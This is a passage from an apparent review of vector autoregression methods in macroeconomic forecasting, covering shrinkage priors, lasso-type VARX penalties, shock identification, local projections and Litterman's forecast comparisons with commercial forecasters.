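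Giannone and his co-authors reported very good out-of-sample forecasts and accurate impulse responses, with far fewer subjective choices for the forecaster. González-Casasús and Schorfheide note that earlier economists had already used the marginal likelihood for this purpose, but call the paper very influential. In their own calculations, using models based on the paper's medium and large VARs, they find that shrinkage generally helps. They also find that adjusting the tightness reduces the differences in accuracy between lag lengths. With a well-chosen λ, a forecaster who includes two unnecessary lags loses much less accuracy than the information criteria of the previous section would suggest.

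A score built from predictive densities can depend heavily on a few extreme months, since a model that gives almost no probability to what happened in April 2020 receives a huge penalty. *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* tests a way of estimating such scores in a VAR of this type, and also tries a version of the model that allows for occasional extreme errors.

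### Penalties that set coefficients to zero

The Minnesota prior leaves almost every coefficient a little above or below zero. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, sets many of them to exactly zero. It minimizes the sum of squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For uncorrelated regressors, this moves each estimate toward zero by a fixed amount, stopping if it reaches zero. If that amount is 0.06, an estimate of 0.20 becomes 0.14 and one of 0.05 becomes 0. A normal prior that also reduced 0.20 to 0.14 would multiply both estimates by 0.7, leaving the second at 0.035.

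In *Large Vector Auto Regressions*, Song and Bickel (2011) adapted the lasso to VARs. They penalized own lags separately from other variables' lags and made the penalty grow with the lag, as Litterman had done through prior variances. One of their versions also removed coefficients in groups, so that a variable's past affected either all the other variables or none. They thought this too strong an assumption for economic data and offered alternatives without it.

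Nicholson and colleagues extended these methods to exogenous variables in VARX-L, a family of penalties for the VARX. The forecaster first rescales every series to a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and then minimizes

sum of squared errors + κ × (penalty on the A's + penalty on the B's)

A larger κ means more shrinkage, unlike a larger λ in the Minnesota prior, which means less. The group penalties use the square root of the sum of squared coefficients in each group, multiplied by the square root of the group's size so that large groups have no advantage. These penalties either keep a whole group or set all its coefficients to zero.

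| Penalty | Endogenous coefficients that drop out together | Exogenous coefficients that drop out together |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (lasso) | None, each drops out alone | None, each drops out alone |
| Lag group | All k² at one lag | One variable's k effects at one lag |
| Own/other group | All own lags, or all other variables' lags, at one lag | One variable's k effects at one lag |
| Endogenous-first | One equation's k coefficients at one lag, along with its exogenous ones | One equation's m coefficients at one lag |

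Two further versions, sparse lag and sparse own/other, add a small lasso penalty that can set individual coefficients to zero within a group that stays in the model.

The endogenous-first penalty is the only one that ranks the two kinds of variable. For equation i and lag ℓ, let a be the row of coefficients on y and b the row on x. The penalty is

√(sum of squares of a and b) + √(sum of squares of b)

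The exogenous coefficients, b, appear in both terms. The second term can set b to zero while a stays in the model, but only the first term can remove a, and it removes b too. Exogenous variables can therefore enter at a given lag only if the endogenous ones do, and s cannot exceed p.

Nicholson and colleagues suggest this penalty when it is unclear whether the exogenous series will help. It makes less sense when those series take effect after a long delay. If oil prices take three quarters to reach consumer prices, the third lag of oil can enter the inflation equation only along with the third lag of the domestic variables, which may be pure noise.

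To choose κ, they split the sample into thirds. They estimated the model on the first third with ten values of κ, forecast through the second third, and kept the value with the smallest squared error. They used the last third only for evaluation. They used direct regressions to forecast four quarters ahead.

### How VARX-L forecast

The first test used 20 quarterly American series as y and 20 others as x, with four lags of each, giving 3,200 lag coefficients. The second used 40 series as y and 128 as x, giving 26,880 coefficients. The third used the 20 American series from the first test as x to forecast Canadian money, industrial production, GDP and the exchange rate with the United States. The table gives squared errors relative to those of a forecast that always equals the past average. These errors are pooled across all the series in y, so they do not show how well any one series was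 forecast.

| Method | US, 20 + 20, 1 quarter | US, 20 + 20, 4 quarters | US, 40 + 128, 1 quarter | US, 40 + 128, 4 quarters | Canada, 1 quarter | Canada, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own/other group | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Sparse own/other | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Basic (lasso) | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Sparse lag | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
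| Endogenous-first | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Lag group | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| Least squares, BIC | 0.95 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| Least squares, AIC | 5.02 | 7.84 | 1.98 | 2.51 | 1.37 | 1.77 |

The best result in the first test, 0.78, corresponds to an RMSFE about 12 per cent lower than the past average's. Hardly any method in the American tests beat the past average by more than a few per cent a year ahead. AIC failed because the largest model it could choose had 161 coefficients per equation, about as many as there were quarters of data. As the number of coefficients approaches the number of quarters, the residuals shrink toward zero and the log determinant of their covariance matrix falls faster than the penalty rises.

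For Canada, adding the American predictors lowered the squared error of the sparse lag version from 0.851 to 0.827 one quarter ahead, and from 0.962 to 0.913 four quarters ahead. The RMSFE therefore fell by only 1.4 and 2.6 per cent, but forecasts improved under every penalty when the American series were included. The formal comparison of models also eliminated every version without these series.

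BIC never selected the American series because it could only include or exclude all 20 together, and even one lag of each adds 80 coefficients. With 150 quarters of data, BIC would favor including them only if the error variance in each of the four equations fell by about half. The main advantage of VARX-L over choosing lag lengths is that its penalties can keep a few useful predictors and discard the rest.

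The comparison with the Bayesian VAR is harder to interpret. Nicholson and colleagues attribute its poor results to its inability to set coefficients to zero, but Litterman's belief about own lags seems to have mattered more than the number of zeros. Their Bayesian VAR put x and y into one joint VAR and followed Bańbura and colleagues, so it did not shrink other variables' lags more than own lags. The own/other penalty treated the two differently and was the most accurate in the first test, while setting only 30 per cent of the coefficients to zero. The sparse own/other version set 71 per cent to zero and was almost exactly as accurate. The treatment of own lags cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the plain lasso also beat the Bayesian VAR without treating them differently.

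Other results suggest that the Bayesian VAR was at a disadvantage. In a fourth test, Nicholson and colleagues left the American series in their original, drifting form and shrank the coefficients toward a random walk. The own/other version's squared error was 18 per cent lower than the random walk's, while the Bayesian VAR's was 35 per cent higher. Bańbura and colleagues found large improvements over a random walk for employment and prices with a similar method, though on monthly data and for only three series.

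Nicholson and colleagues also ran six simulations with five endogenous and five exogenous variables, and designed most of them to suit one of their penalties. Their methods beat least squares and the Bayesian VAR in all six, including one in which no coefficient was zero. The Bayesian VAR did worse than even least squares with AIC in four. Several designs were hard tests for the Bayesian VAR because they put large coefficients on the fourth lag, where its Minnesota prior is tightest.

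The real-data tests also cover an unusually calm period. The forecasts start in 1992 or 1993 and end in the third quarter of 2007, or the last quarter of 2008 for the drifting series. They exclude the pandemic, the long period of near-zero interest rates and most or all of the financial crisis. Relationships estimated in one part of such a sample are likely to hold in the next, which favours any method that tunes its penalty on past forecasts.

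Except in the Canadian test, the American predictors are exogenous in name only. In the second test, x consists mostly of components of the totals in y, such as the output of single industries when y contains industrial production. These components cannot plausibly be treated as unaffected by y. This does not invalidate the forecasts, but the results do not support using the same models to estimate what would happen if x took a different path.

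### Sparse or dense

A model is sparse if a few predictors have all the influence, and dense if many have a little each. It is hard to tell which is true of macroeconomic data because the predictors are so highly correlated. If two standardized series have a correlation of 0.95, a model with coefficients of 0.2 and 0 and one with 0.1 and 0.1 make forecasts with a root-mean-square difference of only 0.03. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, no realistic sample can distinguish the two models. The lasso may keep the first series this year and the second next year without much change in the forecast.

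The most direct evidence favours dense models. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri estimated the probability that a given predictor belonged in a model, without assuming that it was high or low. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020) summarizes their finding that five of their six economic applications were not sparse, and examines how far this result depends on their choice of prior.

Some recent work has kept the Minnesota prior for the same reason. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) uses it because Cross and co-authors (2020) found that it forecast better than the horseshoe and Dirichlet-Laplace priors, which push most coefficients almost to zero but let a few stay large. *Forecasting Thai inflation from univariate Bayesian regression perspective* (2025) cites the same study as evidence that American data are dense, so the two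 papers count as one piece of evidence.

*Bayesian inference of sparsity in stable vector autoregressive processes* (2026) fitted vector autoregressions to 20 quarterly American series under several priors. When the priors did not force the system to be stationary, all of the coefficient sets drawn under the sparse prior were stationary, while none of those drawn under the two dense priors were. Forecasts from a non-stationary system can eventually explode, so the sparse prior has an advantage at long horizons. This advantage matters less for the next quarter or two, and a forecaster can also impose stationarity directly.

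In *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, Gruber and Kastner (2022) found that sparse priors forecast better for some variables and periods and dense priors for others, and that averaging the forecasts with weights that change over time combined the strengths of both. *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models* (2020) shrinks the coefficients and then sets the smallest to zero, arguing that this can help even when the data show little sign of sparsity.

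The width of the forecast ranges matters as well as the central forecast. *Bayesian Shrinkage in High-Dimensional VAR Models* (2025) compares five methods, including the horseshoe, the lasso and ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients much as a normal prior does. Another, nonparametric shrinkage, was fast to compute, but in complex models its intervals contained the true values too rarely.

For the endogenous variables, a Minnesota prior with its tightness estimated from the data is the safer default. It keeps the distinction between a variable's own lags and those of other variables, which did well in the VARX-L tests, and it does not require choosing among near-identical predictors. Sparse penalties are more attractive for a long list of exogenous candidates, because many may be irrelevant and the forecaster has to collect and update every series that stays in the model. Neither approach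 helps if the relationships are nonlinear. *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors* (Clark, Huber and Koop, 2025) added a few shared nonlinear terms to a large Bayesian VAR and obtained noticeably better forecasts of the range of outcomes.

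## Identifying shocks, and what identification adds to a forecast

Lag lengths and shrinkage concern the coefficients on past values, which are most of what a forecaster needs. A central bank that wants to know how a higher interest rate would affect the economy must also work out what caused the innovations, because an unexpected change in the interest rate may partly reflect the bank's own response to economic news.

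### One covariance matrix, many explanations

A structural VAR writes the innovations as

eₜ = Hεₜ

where ε contains k structural shocks, each with a variance of 1 and uncorrelated with the others. Each column of H gives the immediate effects of one shock on all the variables. The data supply only one condition on H, which is HH′ = Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the innovations.

The equation Σ = HH′ is not enough to find H, because Σ is symmetric and has only k(k + 1)/2 different entries, while H has k². The economist must supply the other k(k − 1)/2 conditions, which means one for a system of two variables, six for four, and 15 for Sims's system of six. Sims (2002), in *Structural VAR's*, shows the same thing with a rotation, a matrix Q for which QQ′ = I. If H fits the data, so does HQ, because HQQ′H′ = HH′.

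This example uses invented numbers for a VAR of output growth and the central bank's interest rate. Growth innovations have a standard deviation of 1 point, interest-rate innovations have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and their covariance is 0.3. The example assumes only two structural shocks, one to demand and one to policy. Here are three of the infinitely many matrices relating the shocks to the innovations that fit these numbers.

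| Assumption about the same quarter | Demand shock: growth, rate | Policy shock: growth, rate | Change in growth if a policy shock raises the rate by 1 point | Policy's share of the variance of growth innovations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth does not respond to policy | 1.00, 0.30 | 0, 0.40 | 0 | 0% |
| The bank does not respond to demand | 0.80, 0 | 0.60, 0.50 | +1.20 | 36% |
| Both respond | 0.96, 0.40 | −0.28, 0.30 | −0.93 | 8% |

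No amount of data on growth and the interest rate can tell these three apart.

### Why the ordinary forecast does not change

With one lag, next quarter's values are c + Ay_T + Hε_T₊₁. The shocks average zero whatever has happened before, so the forecast is c + Ay_T, which does not contain H. Substituting once more gives c + Ac + A²y_T for the quarter after. The error of that second forecast is Hε_T₊₂ + AHε_T₊₁, and its covariance matrix is

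HH′ + AHH′A′ = Σ + AΣA′

H drops out again, so the margin of error is also the same for every row of the table. More lags and longer horizons add terms but do not change the argument. Cooley and LeRoy (1985), in *Atheoretical Macroeconometrics*, argue more generally that we can use a VAR without structural assumptions to answer only questions whose answer is the same in every version that fits the data equally well. Forecasts and Granger causality both meet this condition.

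Identification can affect a forecast if the economist imposes more conditions than necessary, because the extra ones also restrict how the model can fit the data. Extra conditions on H alone don't change the least-squares lag coefficients and can change only the forecast's margin of error. Extra conditions on long-run effects usually change the lag coefficients as well.

### When it does change

Suppose the bank plans to set its rate 1 point above the model's forecast for next quarter. A conditional forecast that ignores identification uses the usual relation between the two innovations, so it raises predicted growth by 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 points. If the third row of the table is correct, growth will instead fall by 0.93 points.

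Sims describes two ways to handle such a scenario when policy disturbances are correlated with the others, and finds neither satisfying. An analyst can let the other disturbances move with policy as they did in the past, which attributes the whole correlation to policy and gives 1.2 in the example. Or the analyst can hold the other disturbances fixed, which attributes the correlation to the bank's response to the economy and gives zero. These results are in the second and first rows of the table, respectively, so an analyst who uses either method has chosen an H.

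An analyst can build a policy scenario without identifying all of H, however. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, study a policymaker who picks a path for the interest rate and carries it out through a surprise in each period. They show that the only part of H that affects the best path is the column for the policy shock. Identifying one column requires k − 1 conditions, so five are enough in a six-variable system. If the bank announces the path in advance, the analyst needs several columns, one for each kind of policy news, but does not have to tell the kinds apart.

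### Whether an ordering is an assumption

Early users of VARs mostly filled in H by ordering the variables. Within the quarter, each shock could affect its own variable and those after it in the list, but none before it. H is then lower triangular, with exactly k(k − 1)/2 zeros above the diagonal. Software computes it as the Cholesky factor of Σ. In the example, putting growth first gives the first row of the table, and putting the interest rate first gives the second.

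Cooley and LeRoy objected that many researchers treated this step as a harmless convention and then described the results as causes and effects. They worked through a model of money and income in which money responds to income within the period with coefficient θ, and income to money with coefficient γ. The money innovation is then

(money shock + θ × income shock)/(1 − θγ)

The money innovation is a pure money shock only if θ is zero, which a Granger test cannot establish. If the third row of the table is correct, the interest-rate innovation is 0.40 times the demand shock plus 0.30 times the policy shock, so demand accounts for 64 per cent of its variance. A researcher who placed the interest rate first in a recursive ordering would attribute all of that variance to policy.

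Leamer made the same criticism of variance decompositions, which divide each variable's forecast errors among the shocks, as in the last column of the table. Sims had reported in 1980 that money innovations were the main source of variation in prices. Leamer accepted that Sims meant this as description, but expected most readers to blame the Federal Reserve. The reported share depends on the order of the variables, and Leamer saw no special reason for H to be triangular. Sims's order was money, output, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices, which Leamer recognised as a fairly traditional macroeconomic model with import prices added as an afterthought. Putting money first rules out any response by the Federal Reserve to the other variables within the quarter.

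Some researchers defended their results by showing that other orderings gave similar ones. Kilian (2011), in *Structural Vector Autoregressions*, calls this exercise senseless, since it requires the researcher to be certain that the system is recursive but know nothing about the order. Four variables already have 24 orderings, and Sims's six have 720. Even if all the orderings agreed, that would not show the results were right. In Kilian's example, a demand shock raises a good's price by 1 and its quantity by 0.5, while a supply shock lowers the price by 0.5 and raises the quantity by 1. The two effects on the covariance cancel out, so the innovations in price and quantity are uncorrelated. Both orderings then wrongly imply that each shock moves only one of the two variables.

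Cooley and LeRoy concluded that VARs were no use for analysing interventions. Sims (1986), in *Are Forecasting Models Usable for Policy Analysis?*, replied that the identifying assumptions in any model used for decisions are uncertain, but that those in a VAR allow this uncertainty to be measured. He then identified a small VAR for monetary policy to show how.

Cooley and LeRoy were right that a VAR cannot reveal causes without theory, and the reply accepts this. But their conclusion was too strong. An economist can apply different sets of assumptions to the same estimated VAR and see how much the answer depends on them, which would have been very hard with a 200-equation model. The usual error bands do not include the chance that the assumptions are false, because they are calculated as if the assumptions were true. Kilian credits the criticism with prompting the work on explicitly structural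 VARs, which began in 1986. Most of the work since then has been a search for credible identifying assumptions.

### Delays

The most common conditions are zeros in H that represent delays. Sims admits that they do not come from elaborate economic theory, but thinks people can judge them by watching how real institutions behave. Kilian lists several kinds of delay. People cannot react to figures that a statistical agency has not yet published. A firm that decides to invest needs time to order and install the equipment. Legislators change petrol taxes slowly, so these taxes do not respond to this month's economy. Drivers can't store much petrol, so they have little reason to react before a tax change takes effect. The zeros need not make H triangular, and an economist can also set an entry of H to a value from another study.

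A delay that is plausible in monthly data may not be plausible in quarterly data. Higher interest rates probably have little effect on output within a month, but they may affect it within a quarter, in which case the zero in the first row of the table is wrong. Delays also help little with financial variables, because share prices, exchange rates and interest rates can all react to one another within a day. In *Does Monetary Policy Generate Recessions?*, Sims and Zha (1998) complained that studies of monetary policy still relied on unreasonable assumptions and called for careful economic argument instead.

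### Long-run effects

In 1989, Olivier Blanchard and Danny Quah proposed identifying shocks by their long-run effects. Their VAR contains output growth and unemployment, driven by a supply shock and a demand shock, and they assumed that demand shocks have no permanent effect on the level of output. The responses of growth to a demand shock must therefore add up to zero over time. This one restriction is enough to identify the shocks in a two-variable VAR, and many economists who would disagree about what happens within a quarter accept it.

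The immediate effects then depend on the estimated long-run effects. Apply the idea to the policy shock in the growth and interest-rate example, with one lag. The condition becomes

(1 − a₂₂) × (effect on growth) + a₁₂ × (effect on the rate) = 0

where a₂₂ is the coefficient of the interest rate on its own past and a₁₂ is that of growth on the past interest rate. Let a₁₂ be 0.1, so that growth recovers after the initial fall. If a₂₂ is 0.80, a policy shock that raises the rate by 1 point lowers growth by 0.5 points in the same quarter. If a₂₂ is 0.90 the fall is 1 point, and at 0.95 it is 2 points. Interest rates are so persistent that these values are hard to distinguish in a short sample.

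*When Do Long-Run Identifying Restrictions Give Reliable Results?* (Faust and Leeper, 1997) re-estimates the Blanchard-Quah model with eight lags on US data from 1948 to 1992.

| Share of forecast-error variance due to demand | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Output, 1 quarter ahead | 99.9% | 52.8 to 100% |
| Output, 24 quarters ahead | 55.3% | 17.7 to 80.8% |
| Output, 40 quarters ahead | 42.6% | 12.5 to 67.6% |
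| Unemployment, 1 quarter ahead | 43.9% | 2.4 to 93.6% |

These ranges are wide, but they still understate the uncertainty because they assume that eight lags is exactly right. Faust and Leeper proved that, without a limit on the number of lags, any test that rejects a true hypothesis of zero response at most 5 per cent of the time will also reject a false one at most 5 per cent of the time, however long the sample.

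The proof starts from any economy in which the response is not zero and rotates the shocks so that it becomes zero. This leaves the data unchanged but gives the demand shock a permanent effect on output, say of 1 per cent. Subtracting 0.001 percentage points from each of 1,000 later responses removes that effect. The new economy satisfies both the long-run condition and the hypothesis of a zero response, but it produces almost the same data as the original. A test that rejects the hypothesis in the original economy will therefore also reject it in the new one, where it is true.

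Faust and Leeper suggest assuming a maximum number of lags that is small relative to the sample, or requiring the effect to be zero from a fixed horizon onward, such as 40 quarters. They also suggest identifying the model by short-run conditions and then checking whether its long-run effects are sensible. This last suggestion seems the safest, because the rest of the model then doesn't depend on the long-run estimates.

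A two-variable model also has to merge the many shocks in a real economy, and more data would not solve this problem. The estimated supply shock combines changes in oil prices, labour supply and productivity, and in general it also includes some demand. Sims gives the example of two technology shocks, weather and science. If only science has a lasting effect on output, the Blanchard-Quah scheme fails.

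### Signs

According to Sims, researchers often adjusted their VARs until the responses looked reasonable. In work on monetary policy, this usually meant that a tightening raised interest rates, eventually lowered prices and the money stock, and did not raise output. Sims pointed out that these criteria are identifying assumptions too, although nobody listed them as such. If a researcher discards every version in which prices rise after a tightening, the published finding that prices fall is not evidence that a tightening lowers them.

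Sign restrictions make the practice explicit. The economist states the signs in advance, a computer draws many random rotations Q, and the economist keeps those for which HQ has the stated signs. In the example, suppose a demand shock must not lower either variable, and a policy shock must not lower the interest rate or raise growth.

The main weakness is that these conditions give a range of effects rather than a single value. For a typical policy shock, any effect on growth between 0 and −0.8 points satisfies them. The shocks at the −0.8 end barely move the interest rate, so a policy shock that raises the rate by 1 point can have no effect on growth or lower it by any amount. A longer sample would make the estimates of the range's ends more precise but would not reduce the range to a single value.

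A chart with a line through the middle of the accepted responses can hide this. If the computer draws the angle of rotation evenly, the middle response of growth is −0.45, but −0.1 and −0.7 fit the data equally well. The middle value comes entirely from how the computer draws Q. For policymakers in this position, Kitagawa and Martinalli offer a method that chooses the path with the lowest expected loss under the least favourable acceptable rotation. An economist can also narrow the range with further sign restrictions, but must then defend them.

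### Evidence from outside the VAR

An external instrument is a series z, from outside the VAR, that is correlated with the shock of interest and uncorrelated with the other shocks. Two well-known sources of instruments are Christina and David Romer's record of American monetary policy decisions and changes in interest-rate futures in the minutes around a central bank's announcement.

Because z is related to the innovations only through the policy shock, its covariances with them are proportional to that shock's effects:

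cov(z, growth innovation)/cov(z, rate innovation) = effect on growth/effect on the rate

Even a very noisy series can recover the relative size of the effects. Suppose the series z is the policy shock plus unrelated noise with a variance of 3, and the third row of the table gives the true effects. Regressing the two innovations on z gives −0.07 for growth and 0.075 for the interest rate. Each estimate is a quarter of the true effect, but their ratio of −0.93 is correct.

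Contamination by another shock is much more harmful than noise. If z also contains a tenth of the demand shock, perhaps because the bank had seen early figures on spending, the ratio becomes −0.184/0.34 = −0.54, so the estimated fall in growth is little more than half the true one. In a short sample the instrument must also be reasonably strong, because the ratio becomes erratic when the covariance in the denominator is close to zero.

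Kitagawa and Martinalli used the Romers' series to identify a VAR on American data up to the end of 2005. They then chose the path of the federal funds rate for the next eight quarters that would best close the output gap and stabilize inflation. When they treated the estimates as exact, the path was substantially tighter than the one the Federal Reserve followed. Averaging over the uncertainty in the estimates gave a smoother and more moderate path, though still tighter than the actual one. Either path would have required large surprises for several quarters in a row. They acknowledge that the public would be unlikely to keep being surprised, which is an instance of the Lucas critique. When they assumed instead that the Federal Reserve announced its path, the recommendation based on exact estimates changed shape and sign, while the one that averaged over uncertainty was still a tightening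 followed by some easing.

### A shock series as an exogenous variable

If z is a direct measure of a shock, the economist can put it in a VARX:

yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + B₀zₜ + B₁zₜ₋₁ + … + eₜ

The dynamic multipliers of z are then the impulse responses to the shock, provided z is unrelated to the remaining errors. This is plausible if z measures decisions that had nothing to do with the state of the economy. Petrol taxes might meet this condition, for the reasons Kilian gives.

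The alternative is to make z the first variable in an ordinary VAR and use the triangular H. If both models include the same lags of y and z, their estimated effects in the first quarter are identical, because in each case least squares relates y to the part of z that past data do not explain. The estimated effects can differ in later quarters because only the VAR has an equation for z.

For instance, suppose that growth follows

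gₜ = 0.5gₜ₋₁ − 0.4zₜ − 0.3zₜ₋₁ + eₜ

After a one-unit shock to z, the VARX gives a response of −0.4 in the first quarter and 0.5 × (−0.4) − 0.3 = −0.50 in the second, assuming z returns to zero. If a fifth of z typically carries over into the next quarter, the VAR adds 0.2 × (−0.4) and gives −0.58, because it includes the movement in z that has usually followed a shock. The VAR is the better choice if z is predictable from its own past or from y, because its first equation, which models z, reveals this predictability and its impulse responses account for it. If z is a pure shock, the true coefficients in that equation are all zero, and the VARX avoids estimating them.

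Noise in z has the same effect here as noise in an instrument. The noise above shrinks the first-quarter responses of growth and the interest rate to a quarter of their true size. Dividing the growth response by the interest rate response corrects for this and gives the effect on growth of a 1-point rise in the interest rate.

A good shock series is not much use for routine forecasting. If nobody can predict z, the forecaster must set its future values to zero. Past values of z help only if they contain information about future growth that past growth and interest rates do not. The series is most useful in scenarios, where the forecaster chooses a future value for z and wants to estimate its effect. Even then, B₀ is estimated from past surprises and applies to a new kind of policy only if z is super exogenous.

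### Local projections

A VAR obtains responses at long horizons by iterating one-period equations. Òscar Jordà proposed in 2005 to estimate each of them by its own regression, called a local projection:

gₜ₊ⱼ = constant + βⱼzₜ + past values of all the variables + error

The coefficient βⱼ is the response of growth after j quarters. The regression is the same one used for direct forecasting in the earlier sections, but only this coefficient is of interest here.

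Local projections do not solve the identification problem. An economist who has no measured shock can use the interest rate instead, but must then decide whether to include this quarter's growth among the controls. This is equivalent to choosing an ordering, with growth first if it is included and the interest rate first if it is not.

In 2021, Mikkel Plagborg-Møller and Christian Wolf proved that the two methods estimate the same impulse responses if the number of lags is unrestricted and the sample is unlimited. In a VAR with one lag, for example, later innovations are unrelated to yₜ, so a regression of yₜ₊₂ on yₜ recovers A², the same matrix that iteration uses.

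In real samples the methods differ, because a VAR with few lags extrapolates from short-run relations and a local projection does not. Li, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf compared them in 2024 by simulating data from many estimated models, so they knew the true responses. González-Casasús and Schorfheide summarize the results as a trade-off between bias and variance, with each method more accurate in some cases.

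To illustrate the size of the trade-off, suppose that four-fifths of any deviation in a single series remains in the next quarter, and that there are 144 quarters of data. The true response after eight quarters is 0.8⁸ = 0.17. In large-sample theory, the estimate iterated from an autoregression has a standard error of 0.084, and the local projection estimate has one of 0.137. If the autoregression is slightly wrong and its eight-quarter response has a bias of 0.108, the two methods have the same root mean squared error. Even then, the autoregression's 95 per cent interval contains the true response only about 75 per cent of the time, because the interval is too narrow to allow for the bias.

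The strongest evidence for local projections concerns their confidence intervals. Overlapping forecast periods make the usual standard errors unreliable, but José Luis Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller showed in 2021 that controlling for extra lags alleviates the problem. In 2026, with Eric Qian and Wolf, they studied VARs with the local misspecification described earlier. An extra lag removes the resulting bias from a local projection, so its intervals contain the true response more reliably than a VAR's do.

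These comparisons depend on how many lags each method uses. Ludwig showed in 2026 that a sequence of increasingly large VARs reproduces a local projection exactly, even in a finite sample. He therefore argues that comparisons should match the methods by model size, not by number of lags. Adding lags to a VAR removes much of its bias, but also much of its advantage in precision. For a central estimate, a VAR with many lags and some shrinkage is a reasonable choice. If the margin of error matters more, as in a claim that a policy had no effect, a local projection with an extra lag is safer.

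## Forecast accuracy against structural models and professional forecasters

A VAR can forecast without the many identifying assumptions that large structural models needed, and the professionals who ran those models also added their judgement. From May 1980, Litterman issued monthly forecasts of the American economy from a small Bayesian VAR. *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* (Litterman, 1986) compared five years of these forecasts with those of Chase Econometrics, Data Resources (DRI) and Wharton, which sold forecasts from structural models.

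### Five years of published forecasts

Litterman's model had six variables: real GNP, the GNP deflator (a broad price index), real business investment, unemployment, the money supply and the three-month Treasury bill rate. Each equation had 37 coefficients, one for the constant and the rest for six quarterly lags of every variable, and a Minnesota prior shrank them. Litterman published the model's forecasts without adjusting them. A personal computer could estimate the model and produce a forecast in about three minutes, while commercial forecasting services cost thousands of dollars a year.

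The first forecast showed unemployment rising from 6.1 per cent to above 11 per cent by the end of 1982. The three services expected a peak between 7.5 and 8.2 per cent. Unemployment actually peaked at 10.8 per cent in late 1982.

The table gives RMSFEs from the second quarter of 1980 to the first quarter of 1985. Errors for GNP and the deflator are percentages of the actual level, and errors for unemployment are in percentage points. "Best service" is whichever of the three had the lowest error at that horizon.

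| Series | Forecaster | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 6 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GNP | Bayesian VAR | 0.83 | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.96 |
| | Best service | 0.70 | 2.47 | 3.23 | 3.48 |
| GNP deflator | Bayesian VAR | 0.49 | 2.97 | 5.57 | 8.03 |
| | Best service | 0.34 | 1.33 | 2.63 | 4.21 |
| Nominal GNP | Bayesian VAR | 1.00 | 3.57 | 5.13 | 6.47 |
| | Best service | 0.80 | 3.13 | 5.14 | 6.34 |
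| Unemployment | Bayesian VAR | 0.22 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 1.70 |
| | Best service | 0.21 | 1.11 | 1.53 | 1.67 |

The services' forecasts were more accurate than the VAR's for the current quarter (labelled "1 quarter" here). At six quarters, the VAR's error was 42 per cent lower than the best service's for real GNP and 27 per cent lower for unemployment. Its price errors were about twice as large as the best service's from two quarters onward. For nominal GNP, which combines output and prices, the VAR was about as accurate as the services at the longer horizons because its output and price errors partly cancelled. If these errors had been unrelated, the nominal error at eight quarters would have been about 8.6 per cent instead of 6.5.

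Inflation had looked like one of the method's strengths. In 1979 Litterman tested a similar seven-variable model on the preceding few years, using only the figures available to forecasters in each month. Chase's inflation forecasts four quarters ahead had errors about two-thirds larger than the model's. Although the test was careful, the model lost this advantage over the next five years.

Twenty quarters are also very few for judging forecasts two years ahead. Litterman simulated 100 artificial histories from the estimated model to see how much its RMSFE would vary by luck. The VAR's advantage over the best service never exceeded 1.6 of the resulting standard errors for real GNP, or 1.1 for unemployment. Its disadvantage on the deflator was between 2.5 and 3.6 standard errors at every horizon, so the failure on inflation is the one result that luck can hardly explain. (The simulation treats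 the services' errors as fixed. All four forecasters went through the same recession, so a test on the differences between their errors, such as Diebold and Mariano's, might have been sharper, but it did not exist yet.)

Litterman also counted how often each forecaster came closest to the outcome. The VAR did so in 34.8 per cent of 1,604 forecasts, DRI in 27.3, Wharton in 21.6 and Chase in 16.4. This count favours a forecaster whose forecasts differ from the others. If the three services had always published the same number and the VAR had been equally accurate, the VAR would have come closest about half the time. The services' forecasts were similar but not identical, so a share of 35 per cent is compatible with equal accuracy.

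Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston made a separate comparison in 1986. According to *Forecasts of Inflation from VAR Models* (Webb, 1994), Litterman's forecasts of real GNP growth and unemployment were more accurate than those of six competitors at horizons of one to eight quarters. His inflation forecasts were typically the worst of the group, with errors often double those of the best forecaster.

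### Judgement and exogenous paths

The comparison with the VAR tested commercial forecasters' choices as well as their models. To run a large structural model, a forecaster first had to choose future values for the exogenous variables, such as government spending, which the VAR did not require. The forecaster then adjusted the results by judgement, which people in the business called "tender loving care". Errors in the published forecasts therefore combined mistakes in the equations, the exogenous values and the forecaster's judgement. Nobody could separate them, because the firms did not publish their unadjusted forecasts.

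Judgement helps most with the current quarter, when monthly figures on interest rates, prices and employment are already coming in. A quarterly VAR does not use these monthly figures. Litterman thought this was why his model did relatively better at longer horizons.

He also suspected that the services were not always trying to be accurate. A firm whose model predicted 11 per cent unemployment might publish 9 per cent, because it could lose credibility with clients if its forecast was far from everyone else's.

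In 1990 McNees measured what judgement added to model forecasts. Four forecasting teams gave him both their published forecasts and the ones their models had produced mechanically. Judgemental adjustment improved 62 per cent of 841 forecasts for one quarter ahead and 57 per cent of forecasts for four quarters ahead. It improved 90 per cent of the one-quarter forecasts of short-term interest rates, which forecasters can observe daily, but only 55 per cent of those for real GNP. It made forecasts of imports worse.

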